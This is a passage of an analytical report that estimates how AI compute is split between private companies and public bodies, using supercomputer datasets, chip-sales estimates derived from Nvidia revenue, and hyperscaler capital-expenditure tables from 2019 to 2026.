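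For companies to own less than half of total capacity, public coverage would have to be less than a fifth of private coverage. If the dataset contains 10–20% of private capacity, it would have to contain less than about 2–4% of public capacity. That is very unlikely, so the finding that companies owned most of the capacity in 2025 doesn't depend on the exact coverage figures.

The 2019 split is less clear. If the data also covered 10% of private capacity and 80% of public capacity that year, the recorded 40:60 split becomes 400 to 75, and companies already owned 84% of the total. The public sector would then have had no majority to lose in the early 2020s. The data do seem to miss a lot of early private capacity. Nvidia's V100 makes up more than 90% of recorded performance between 2019 and 2021, although Google was already running large numbers of TPUs.

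Pilz and colleagues suggest that their data may underestimate the shift to private ownership because companies publish less than public owners do. The data do understate the private share in 2025, but it does not follow that they understate the change since 2019. In the example, the private share rises by 14 percentage points, from 84% to 98%, whereas the recorded figures without mixed machines show a rise of 44 points, from 40% to 84%. The private-to-public ratio rises eightfold in both cases. Undercounting companies by a constant proportion would therefore make the shift in shares look larger than it was but leave the difference in growth rates unchanged.

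### How changing coverage distorts growth

When coverage changes over time,

measured growth = true growth × (final coverage / initial coverage)^(1 / years)

If private coverage halved over six years, as in the earlier example, true growth would be about 3.0× a year, not the measured 2.7×. If coverage doubled instead, the measured rate would be too high by a factor of 2^(1/6), or 1.12, and true growth would be about 2.4× a year.

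Changes in coverage can greatly distort growth estimates over short periods, as a comparison with IDC's figures for China shows. In 2024, the dataset's coverage of Chinese capacity doubled from 10% to 20%, so recorded capacity grew 3.5× while IDC's total grew only 1.7×. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, coverage fell from 14% to 10%, and the dataset showed growth of 1.6× a year compared with IDC's 1.8×. Over all four years the errors partly cancel, and the dataset shows growth of 1.9× a year compared with IDC's 1.8×.

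Private coverage may have fallen. Companies mostly announce only their largest machines, so a company that builds more clusters may leave more of them unannounced. Chips that companies design for their own use are also hard to track, so coverage falls if those chips become a larger share of the total. The world's stock has also grown faster than the recorded private total, but the two growth rates cover different periods.

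The chip table suggests that coverage rose, since the dataset contains 20–37% of H100s but only 8–16% of A100s, the previous generation. The team searched for both chips by name, so the search terms don't explain the difference. Part of it could come from the A100 production figure, which is little more than an educated guess, or from buyers installing more A100s in clusters too small to qualify. Still, news reporting on AI clusters increased greatly after the release of ChatGPT, which very likely made machines easier to find.

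On this evidence, private coverage was somewhat more likely to have risen than to have halved between 2019 and early 2025, so total private capacity may have grown more slowly than the 2.7× rate. But no plausible change in coverage would account for the whole difference between private and public growth. For the two totals to have grown equally fast, private coverage would have had to rise about twelvefold relative to public coverage. If public coverage was constant and private coverage was 15% in 2025, private coverage would have been just over 1% in 2019.

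### Errors in individual entries

A mistake about one machine matters most for the 1.9× growth rate of leading public systems, which is probably based on few machines. Governments usually build only a few systems, and the 90% interval for the public rate is about twice as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as the private one. If machines in both sectors scattered equally around their trend lines, that difference would imply about a quarter as many public machines as private ones. If there were ten public machines spaced evenly over six years, doubling the speed of the last one would raise the fitted rate from 1.9× to 2.0×, while the same change among forty private machines would barely move their 2.7× rate.

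The anonymised Chinese system with about 200,000 chips can't affect the rate, because it has no speed rating. Epoch AI dates it to December 2023 and lists its power capacity as 80 megawatts, twice Frontier's.

Some of the leading private machines may not exist in the form recorded. Oracle advertised a cluster that "scales up to" 65,536 H200 chips, and Epoch AI lists it as the fourth-largest in the world in November 2024. According to the entry's notes, Oracle very likely built the cluster, but this is not certain. Oracle's entries for 32,768 A100s and 16,384 MI300Xs are also based on advertised maximums, as is a CoreWeave entry for 42,000 H200s that ranked first when it appeared. Errors of this kind inflate private capacity only slightly. The 65,536-chip cluster accounts for about 6% of the dataset's total performance, and removing it would lower the private share from 80% to about 79%.

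Epoch AI's start dates tend to be late by design. It counts a machine as operational once at least 80% of its chips are available, and by default waits for a source to confirm this. It dates the full 200,000-chip Colossus to 18 February 2025, although some evidence suggests the machine was running by 4 December 2024. Such delays understate capacity more in sectors that grow faster. A three-month delay leaves out about 22% of capacity in a sector growing 2.7× a year and about 15% in one growing 1.9×.

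The rule for duplicates probably removes some real machines. Pilz and colleagues tried to exclude an entry if they saw more than a 25% chance that it duplicated another, so an entry with a 30% chance of being a duplicate would be excluded even though it is more likely to be a separate machine. Most of the machines wrongly removed are probably private, because companies often describe clusters without naming them. For example, a benchmark result that Microsoft submitted with 10,752 H100s likely comes from a machine already listed under Nvidia and CoreWeave.

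The one-campus rule also lowers the private total by excluding real chips. The analysis leaves out a Google training run on 50,944 TPUs, a venture capital firm's 20,000 H100s, and 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns, because each group of chips might be spread over several sites. The opposite mistake, recording several campuses as one machine, would leave the total correct but overstate the size of the largest machine. This is a particular risk in China, where computing zones with several campuses sometimes report a single combined figure.

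The growth rates exclude planned machines, but listing them makes the dataset go out of date quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI still listed Stargate Abilene, now one of the two largest AI sites in the world, as planned. It also listed a 22,000-chip cluster that the start-up Inflection AI announced in 2023 and may never have finished. *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the dataset from Pilz and colleagues, is now marked as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of data centres. Shares calculated from it today would miss most of the capacity companies have added since.

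Chinese secrecy seems to have reduced the dataset's coverage less than one might expect. The US put several Chinese supercomputing centres on a trade blacklist and restricted exports of AI chips from October 2022, which gave owners reasons to hide machines, especially any containing smuggled chips. The number of Chinese machines added to the dataset fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024, and the comparison with IDC shows no lasting fall in coverage. But that comparison covers the country as a whole, so it can't show whether state-owned or private machines are more likely to be missing.

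### Which machines count as public

Epoch AI classifies a supercomputer as public or private by who owns the chips, regardless of who owns the building or rents the machine. The rule works well for El Capitan, which counts as public because the US Department of Energy owns it, although Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with AMD chips. If Hewlett Packard Enterprise had kept ownership and rented the same hardware to the government, the machine would have counted as private or mixed. Microsoft's isolated AI system for US intelligence agencies counts as private, even though the government uses it for top-secret work.

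State-linked companies are harder to classify. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in 2025, and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, has a state investment fund among its shareholders. Read literally, the rule would classify a machine owned solely by either company as private, while a test of ultimate control might make Humain's machines public. Epoch AI lists both companies' planned machines as mixed. But it lists as private a 100,000-chip cluster in the Middle East that is probably the one Microsoft would run for G42.

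These projects were still plans in May 2025, so their classification doesn't affect the growth rates up to then, but it will matter a lot for later comparisons. Humain's planned first phase is about as fast as El Capitan, and the first phase of Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI, would be nearly six times as fast. If it counted as public, it would replace El Capitan as the fastest public supercomputer.

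A private project counts as mixed if a government pays for more than 25% of it, which creates a similar problem in Europe. The EU plans five "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI lists them as mixed. According to a policy brief from interface, a European think tank, the EU fund would cover about a third of each site's capital cost. If public money ended up covering less than 25% of a site's cost and companies owned the hardware, the same site would count as private.

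Chinese state-owned telecom operators are the largest source of uncertainty in the existing data. Their machines count as private under the rule as written because the operators are companies, but the Chinese state controls those companies. The dataset contains a machine that matches the one used to train TeleChat2, a model from the state-owned China Telecom. Readers cannot check how Epoch AI classified it, because the public data omit the names of Chinese owners and round their machines' specifications to one significant figure.

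China accounts for about 15% of recorded capacity, which limits how much this could matter. If the dataset had labelled all of that capacity private when it should be public, correcting the error would lower the private share in 2025 from 80% to 65%. If none of those machines had existed in 2019, the correction would also raise the growth of total public capacity from 1.8× to about 2.1× a year, still well below the private rate. The real effect must be smaller, because the dataset already lists many Chinese machines as public or mixed.

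Mixed machines made up 11% of capacity in May 2025. The table shows the private share with these machines counted as private, counted as public, or left out. The adjusted column again assumes that the dataset contains 10% of private and 80% of public capacity. Relative growth is the yearly increase in the private-to-public ratio, starting from 40:60 in 2019.

| Mixed machines | Private share | Adjusted for coverage | Relative growth |
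|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as private | 91% | 99% | 1.5× |
| Left out | 90% | 99% | 1.5× |
| Counted as public | 80% | 97% | 1.3× |

The recorded private share varies by 11 percentage points depending on how machines are classified, but by only about two after adjusting for coverage. Even if every mixed machine is counted as public, companies own 69% of recorded capacity at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval.

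Public computing can also be defined by funding and access rather than ownership. Davies and Vipra (2025), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, use "public compute" for initiatives that spend government funds to give particular groups access to computing. These include vouchers for private cloud services, which a list of publicly owned machines would omit.

### How robust the shift is

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge the uneven coverage and therefore do not analyse individual companies or chip types. They still present results by sector, arguing that the shift from public to private ownership is large and appears across the whole dataset. The size of the shift is a good argument for doing so, because the corrections above would have to be several times larger than the evidence suggests for public capacity to have grown as fast as private capacity.

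The shift appears across the whole dataset, but this is weaker support because every part of the dataset depends on what owners chose to announce. The team could check at least the Chinese total in the country shares against IDC's independent estimate. The sector shares have no equivalent check, and the 2019 split is the most vulnerable to error, since a few unreported Google or Amazon clusters could have changed it substantially. The data support faster private growth much better than they support any particular date when companies overtook the public sector.

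## Estimates from chip sales and chip ownership

Counts of supercomputers miss machines that their owners keep secret. Chip sales are harder to hide, because a listed chipmaker has to report its revenue even if its customers never announce what they bought. Epoch AI uses these financial reports to estimate how many AI chips companies have sold since 2022 and how those chips are divided among owners. These estimates cover most of the world's AI compute, whereas the supercomputer counts cover only 10–20%. But the sales-based estimates don't separate public owners from private ones, so they can only set limits on the public share.

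### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of AI compute, so its revenue matters most to these estimates. The company reports revenue from computing hardware and networking equipment separately every quarter. Epoch AI starts from the computing figure, which rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. For the quarter ending in October 2025, for example, the executives put the B300's share of revenue from the Blackwell generation at two-thirds.

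Dividing each chip model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips sold. Multiplying that number by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100 gives H100-equivalents. The table shows the calculation for July to September 2025, using rounded figures from Epoch AI's sales data.

| Nvidia chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | Speed relative to H100 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
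| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1.37 million |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 0.88 million |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 0.13 million |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | under 0.01 million |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | | 2.37 million |

For the B300, $23.3 billion divided by $43,000 per chip is about 541,000 chips. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, that is about 1.37 million H100-equivalents. Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei bring the total for the quarter to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

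Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia doesn't publish them. Epoch AI estimates that the average B300 cost between $38,000 and $49,000. At those prices, the same revenue would buy between 475,000 and 612,000 chips. Epoch AI combines this uncertainty with uncertainty about the revenue split using Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random plausible value for each uncertain input and calculates the number of chips. The published interval covers the middle 90% of the results. For the B300, it runs from 461,000 to 638,000 chips, only a little wider than the range from prices alone, so most of the uncertainty is about price.

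Nvidia has given one set of public shipment figures that can be used to test the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The Hopper figure is a weak test because Epoch AI had raised its price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly to fit Huang's disclosure. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate is about 15% below it. Epoch AI suggests that its estimates of Blackwell prices may be too high, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper, slower variants than the model assumes.

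The Blackwell error affects only recent sales, so it also affects the growth rate. If Nvidia sold 18% more Blackwell chips than the model shows, and they were as fast as assumed, total sales in the third quarter of 2025 were about 10% higher. The annual growth factor since 2022 would then be only about 3% higher.

The estimates for other chipmakers are rougher. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip designer that reports revenue from AI hardware but not the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs with Broadcom in 2025. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the components and divides by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin, but for $2,000 at 50% or $2,860 at 65%. Over that range of margins, the estimated number of TPUs changes by more than 40%.

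These prices also mean that buyers get different amounts of compute per dollar. Google pays around $4,100 for a TPU v6e with 0.93 times the speed of an H100, or $4,400 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's B300 costs about $17,000 per H100-equivalent. Google also has to pay for designing its chips, and rated speed isn't the only thing that matters in a chip, but a ministry buying Nvidia hardware clearly gets much less rated compute for its money. Comparing the two sectors' spending would therefore understate Google's advantage in capacity.

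Epoch AI first estimated sales of Amazon's Trainium2 at 2.5 million chips, based on the size of Amazon's data centres. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the disclosed figure. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates into a total of about 800,000 chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, but it may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

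### Growth in chip sales

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that all the AI chips sold so far had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. The chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling. The total included the overestimate for Trainium2, which added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. It also left out part of the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia's latest accounts ended in October. Epoch AI later estimated a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025.

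Epoch AI also fitted a growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×), which is a doubling time of seven months, with an interval of six to eight months. It fitted this rate to the amount sold each quarter, so the rate measures growth in purchases, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in total computing capacity. The later estimate of 2.5× a year since 2024 also measures growth in purchases. The two rates differ because they start in different years.

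The data behind the 3.3× figure cover Nvidia from early 2022 and Google from late 2022, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so the total jumps in 2024 partly because more companies are counted. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because, it says, the late additions made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its own sales table, however, they account for 25% of the compute sold that quarter, and correcting the Amazon figures would lower this only to about a fifth.

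Refitting the line to the quarterly figures in that table shows how much this matters:

| Chips included | Quarters | Growth in sales |
|---|---|---|
| All | Complete quarters, Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9× a year |
| All | Same, plus the incomplete quarters at each end | 3.4× a year |
| Nvidia only | Complete quarters, Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.3× a year |

Adding the incomplete quarters brings the growth rate for all chips close to the published one, which suggests that Epoch AI included them. The last incomplete quarter contains less than a month of Nvidia's sales, which lowers the estimated growth rate, while the late additions raise it. These two errors happen to roughly cancel, and the rate for Nvidia, the only company with data for the whole period, is also 3.3×, so the published rate is probably about right.

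A single growth rate also hides the 2023 surge, when Nvidia was increasing H100 production. In October 2026 Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and could have been a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July.

Google's purchases show how uneven growth can be from one quarter to the next. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips are faster, the total capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than that of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 combined.

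### Why chip sales grew faster than the machine counts

Chip sales grew 3.3× a year, while the supercomputer data show private capacity growing 2.7× a year. Most of the difference comes from the years covered. The supercomputer data begin in 2019 and include several years of slower growth, while the sales data begin in 2022, shortly before the surge.

Epoch AI has an older estimate that starts in 2019, like the machine counts. It found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year, at a time when Hopper chips made up 77% of that total. This looks too low beside the 2.7× for private machines, but Nvidia's customers include public bodies as well as companies. The fair comparison is with recorded machines in all sectors. If private machines grew 2.7× a year while their share of the total doubled from 40% to 80% over 6.2 years, the total grew by

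2.7 × (0.4 / 0.8)^(1/6.2) ≈ 2.4× a year

Over similar periods, the two methods give 2.3× and 2.4×. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI produced one estimate and contributed to the other, and the Nvidia total leaves out Google's TPUs.

Number formats explain very little of the gap, although the sales data use 8-bit speeds and the main machine counts use 16-bit speeds. The largest effect comes from TPU v4 chips. Rating these chips by their 16-bit speed would add about 13% to total sales in early 2023, when Google was buying many of them, and would lower the fitted growth rate by about 1%.

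Which chips are counted matters more, because the machine counts mostly cover announced Nvidia clusters, while the sales data include the chips that Google and Amazon design. Sales of Google's TPUs have grown quickly since late 2024.

The sales figures can also be used to check independently how much the machine counts miss. Buyers had acquired about 9.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of March 2025. The recorded machines had a combined capacity of roughly 1.1 million, or about 12% of the total, which is within the 10–20% that Pilz and colleagues estimated. Some of the rest was in clusters too small for their dataset, and some had not yet been installed.

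### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Assigning custom chips to their owners is simple. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* assigns all the TPUs sold until the end of 2025 to Google and all the Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys.

Nvidia reports how much of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers as a group. For most quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, it put the share of large cloud providers at 45% to 50%. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia put the share of its top five customers, which also include Meta, at slightly over 50%. These figures appear to include chips bought through server manufacturers as well as those bought directly from Nvidia.

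To divide the group total, Epoch AI uses estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's are shares of Nvidia's total revenue, which includes gaming chips, so Epoch AI converts them into shares of data centre revenue, which was about 88% of the total in 2024. It then adjusts the shares for 2025:

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
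| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital expenditure. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. That is implausible for a company whose spending was growing because of AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to 13%. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, but Oracle leases its buildings and spends mostly on equipment, so its share is more than half of Meta's.

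This evidence is good enough to establish the size of the group but not the exact order within it. The estimates give Amazon and Google the same share in 2025 mainly because no recent evidence distinguishes them. The four cloud providers' shares add up to 46–47%, slightly below the 50% that Nvidia gave for most of the year, so if anything the estimates leave too many chips for everyone else.

For two smaller owners, Epoch AI uses physical evidence instead of revenue shares. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of its two Memphis data centres, which had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From that and later power figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, the chips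 CoreWeave had in operation would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

### Correcting for bulk discounts

A company that accounts for half of Nvidia's revenue gets more than half of its chips if it pays less per chip. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. To correct for this, let p be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the chips. The average price across all buyers is then

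h·p(1 − d) + (1 − h)·p = p(1 − hd)

Hyperscalers pay p(1 − d). Dividing the average price by this gives the number of chips they get for each chip that the same money would buy at the average price:

(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

With h = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the result is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.056. Epoch AI therefore raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%, depending on the discount. Nvidia reports shares of revenue, whereas h is a share of chips. Starting from a revenue share of 50% lowers the factor from 1.056 to 1.053, a negligible difference.

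The same formula shows that revenue is a poor guide to how many chips public laboratories own. For a single laboratory, h is close to zero and the factor becomes 1 / (1 − d). A laboratory that got 50% off, as Oak Ridge reportedly did for the chips in Summit, would have twice as many chips as its share of revenue suggests. There is no evidence that public buyers still get such discounts from Nvidia, but anyone estimating public ownership from sales would have to allow for the possibility.

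### The hyperscalers' growing share

Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute, across all chip types, rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Their share of Nvidia's chips alone is about 60%. The overall figure is higher because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design for themselves. It is probably a slight underestimate, since the data omit the hundreds of thousands of custom chips that Meta has installed.

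The hyperscalers' share of compute rose from 63% to 71% in seven quarters, so the ratio of their compute to everyone else's went from 1.7 to 2.4, an increase of about 1.23× a year. Applying these shares to the cumulative sales figures gives growth of roughly 3.5× a year for hyperscaler compute and roughly 2.9× for everyone else's. Both rates are somewhat too high because the data leave out chips that Amazon, AMD and Huawei sold before 2024.

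Compute owned by everyone outside the five hyperscalers still grew much faster than the 1.9× a year that Pilz and colleagues found for leading public machines. This group includes xAI, CoreWeave, dozens of smaller cloud companies and all Chinese owners, so neither its growth nor its falling share is evidence of how public compute changed.

The hyperscalers' share may stop being a good measure of private concentration in 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom to own directly, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 10–20% of the TPUs made that year. Counting these chips under Anthropic instead of Google would lower the hyperscalers' share, even though private companies would still own them.

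### Unsold, idle, retired and smuggled chips

Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, equal to about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI leaves this inventory out of its ownership totals, but it counts chips that Nvidia has delivered to a server manufacturer and that haven't reached their final owner, because Nvidia records the revenue at delivery. The hyperscalers' totals for a given quarter may therefore include chips that they don't have yet. xAI's total may instead omit chips that it already has, because Epoch AI mostly counts them only once a data centre is running.

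Installation delays have also shortened, at least at CoreWeave. Epoch AI assumes that the company took a full quarter to install new chips in early 2025 but only about five weeks by the end of the year. If every owner had sped up that much while its purchased stock was tripling each year, working capacity would have grown about 18% more than the purchased stock did.

The sales data also count chips that have since been retired. But chips sold before 2024 made up about 1.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the total would be only 8% lower even if owners had scrapped all of them.

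Smuggling affects who owns the chips but not the total number. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought legally since 2022. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia alone. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have gone through server manufacturers and small Asian cloud companies, so the hyperscalers' totals are probably unaffected. The totals for smaller owners outside China are too high if they include chips that were later smuggled into China.

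### How much public bodies could own

These data have no separate category for public owners. Outside China, most of them are grouped under "Other", which holds roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips and also includes smaller cloud companies and businesses such as Tesla. Chinese universities and state laboratories are included in the Chinese totals, which Epoch AI doesn't divide by owner. Epoch AI also assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group, so the data don't show how many belong to state-owned telecom operators.

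Even so, subtracting the companies that Epoch AI identifies gives an upper limit on public ownership. If hyperscalers owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, everyone else owned 29%. xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the world's 20 million, and CoreWeave's 850,000 were about 4%. That leaves 22% for all other public and private owners worldwide. An error of five percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips would change this limit by about three points.

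The true public share must be far lower than 22%. Epoch AI thinks small cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in the "Other" group. Nvidia's chips make up about 60% of the world's compute, so the group's quarter of those chips is about 15% of the world total. If cloud companies own more than half of that, public bodies outside China can own at most 7–8% of the world total through Nvidia chips. China's share, which also includes many private firms, is about 10% of the world total, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

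In the machine counts for spring 2025, public machines made up between 9% and 15% of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents recorded, depending on the version of the data. That is about 100,000 to 165,000 H100-equivalents, or 1–2% of all the compute sold by then. Public bodies must own somewhat more, because the dataset misses some of their machines. But to own 5% of the compute sold, they would need about 475,000 H100-equivalents, which would mean the dataset misses around two-thirds or more of public capacity. That is possible if there are many small university clusters, but Pilz and colleagues expect the dataset to cover public machines much better than that.

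AMD's MI300A chip is mainly for scientific computing, and El Capitan alone uses about 44,500 of the roughly 114,000 that AMD had sold by March 2025. Epoch AI assigns all MI300As to its "Other" category. Even if public laboratories had bought every one, their MI300As would amount to about 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the world total at the end of 2025.

The sales data leave out most of the chips in older public machines, but this omission barely affects these limits. The former record holders Summit, Sunway OceanLight and Frontier together have a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents, around 0.1% of what buyers had acquired by the end of 2025.

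These figures don't give a growth rate for public compute, because an upper limit can fall while the actual amount rises quickly. They do show that public purchases have little effect on the totals. If public bodies owned 2% of the world's compute and doubled it in a year, they would add two percentage points to the growth of the world total, far less than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates. Growth in total sales is therefore a good measure of private growth but provides almost no information about public growth.

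### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" revenue

Nvidia reports revenue from "sovereign AI", a name that suggests public spending. This category made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025, or about $30 billion, which is fifty times the estimated hardware cost of El Capitan. If governments had bought all of that hardware for themselves, the public sector would have been one of Nvidia's largest customers, ahead of Meta.

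Sovereign AI is a marketing term without a clear definition. According to Epoch AI, in practice it covers projects meant to strengthen the AI capabilities or independence of a country other than the United States. Governments usually promote these projects, while companies own them. Many of the owners are cloud companies based outside the US, so most sovereign AI chips probably belong to firms already in the "Other" group. Nvidia says its sovereign AI customers are based mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

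Sovereign AI revenue also leaves out a large part of the public sector. It would not include a US national laboratory's purchases of Nvidia chips, because the term refers to countries other than the US, or any laboratory's purchases from AMD. Using it to measure public investment would therefore count many company purchases as public and miss some of the largest public machines.

Growth in Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue is even harder to interpret than its size. The revenue rises when a government persuades a local cloud company to build a data centre, whether the state pays for half the project or only endorses it. To find out how much of the hardware is public, an analyst would need to know who owns and who paid for the chips in each project.

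## Company accounts and capital spending

Chip sales measure how much hardware the industry bought, but they leave out what buyers spent on buildings, power equipment and the rest of their servers. Listed companies report that spending every quarter as capital expenditure, or capex. These reports are the strongest evidence on private spending because they come directly from the buyers, the annual figures are audited, and the data go back well before 2022. But capex also includes warehouses, satellites and offices, and none of the largest companies reports its AI spending separately.

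### What capital expenditure contains

Capex is money spent on assets that last more than a year. For the owner of a data centre, that means land, buildings, cooling, power equipment, servers and network hardware. Electricity, salaries and rented cloud capacity are operating costs and don't count. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the largest companies' spending, reports how Alphabet, Google's parent company, divided its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About 65% went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the other 35% on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

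Leases are the main reason that two totals for the same company can differ. A finance lease works much like buying on credit. If a company takes a ten-year finance lease on a data centre worth $10 billion, its cash purchases of property and equipment don't change. Under Meta's definition of capex, which adds the principal repaid on such leases, spending rises by around $1 billion a year for ten years. Microsoft's headline figure rises by the full $10 billion as soon as the lease begins. None of the three measures includes operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent.

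Microsoft's capital spending growth varies with the measure used. In the third quarter of 2025, its capital spending including finance leases was $34.9 billion, 74% more than a year earlier, while its cash purchases rose only 30%, to $19.4 billion. A year later, the broader measure was up 30%, to $45.2 billion, but cash purchases had grown faster. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, Microsoft attributed the difference to a smaller share of finance leases and to delays between receiving equipment and paying for it.

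Amazon reports cash purchases after subtracting what it gets from selling equipment and from incentives. The summary of its results doesn't state the amount for the past twelve months, but it can be worked out from operating cash flow (the cash the business generates) and free cash flow (what remains after net purchases of property and equipment). For the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion, so its net purchases were

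168.3 − (−42.4) = $210.7 billion

Much of that money is not spent on AI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes that Amazon's capital budget includes robots and satellites as well as chips, and a large minority of it goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Fitzgerald reports that AWS, the cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald's text gives the share as over 73%.

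### The four companies' spending since 2019

The table shows capital spending in billions of dollars by calendar year, from the companies' annual and quarterly accounts. Amazon's figures are net cash purchases, Alphabet's and Microsoft's are cash purchases, and Meta's include principal repaid on finance leases, which is a small part of its total. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its calendar-year figures are sums of quarterly figures.

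| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.7 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 13.5 | 65.4 | – |
| 2020 | 35.0 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 17.6 | 90.6 | 1.39× |
| 2021 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 122.5 | 1.35× |
| 2022 | 58.3 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 146.6 | 1.20× |
| 2023 | 48.1 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 143.7 | 0.98× |
| 2024 | 77.7 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 55.6 | 225.0 | 1.57× |
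| 2025 | 128.3 | 91.4 | 72.2 | 83.1 | 375.0 | 1.67× |

Capital spending grew an average of 1.34× a year between 2019 and 2025, but 1.62× a year since 2023. Amazon accounts for three quarters of the increase up to 2021, when it was expanding its warehouses and delivery network to handle pandemic orders. The totals don't show the start of the AI boom. They fell slightly in 2023, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled, because the companies were cutting other spending while they bought more chips.

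In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon spent about $172 billion on net purchases, Alphabet spent about $132 billion on the same measure, and Meta's capex was about $86 billion. Microsoft's capex, including finance leases, was about $120 billion, judging from its forecasts for the last quarter and the whole year. Together the four companies spent about $510 billion, up from roughly $284 billion in the same months of 2025 on the same definitions.

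Other totals differ mostly in how they treat Microsoft and Amazon. Fitzgerald's comparison of the third quarter of 2026 with 2024 implies that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, not $225 billion. Including finance leases raises Microsoft's 2024 figure from $55.6 billion to $75.6 billion, and counting Amazon's purchases without subtracting proceeds from sales and incentives adds $5 billion, which explains the gap. For 2025, Microsoft's quarterly announcements, including leases, add up to $118 billion, while Epoch AI puts the company's spending at about $110 billion.

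### How the choice of measure changes the growth rate

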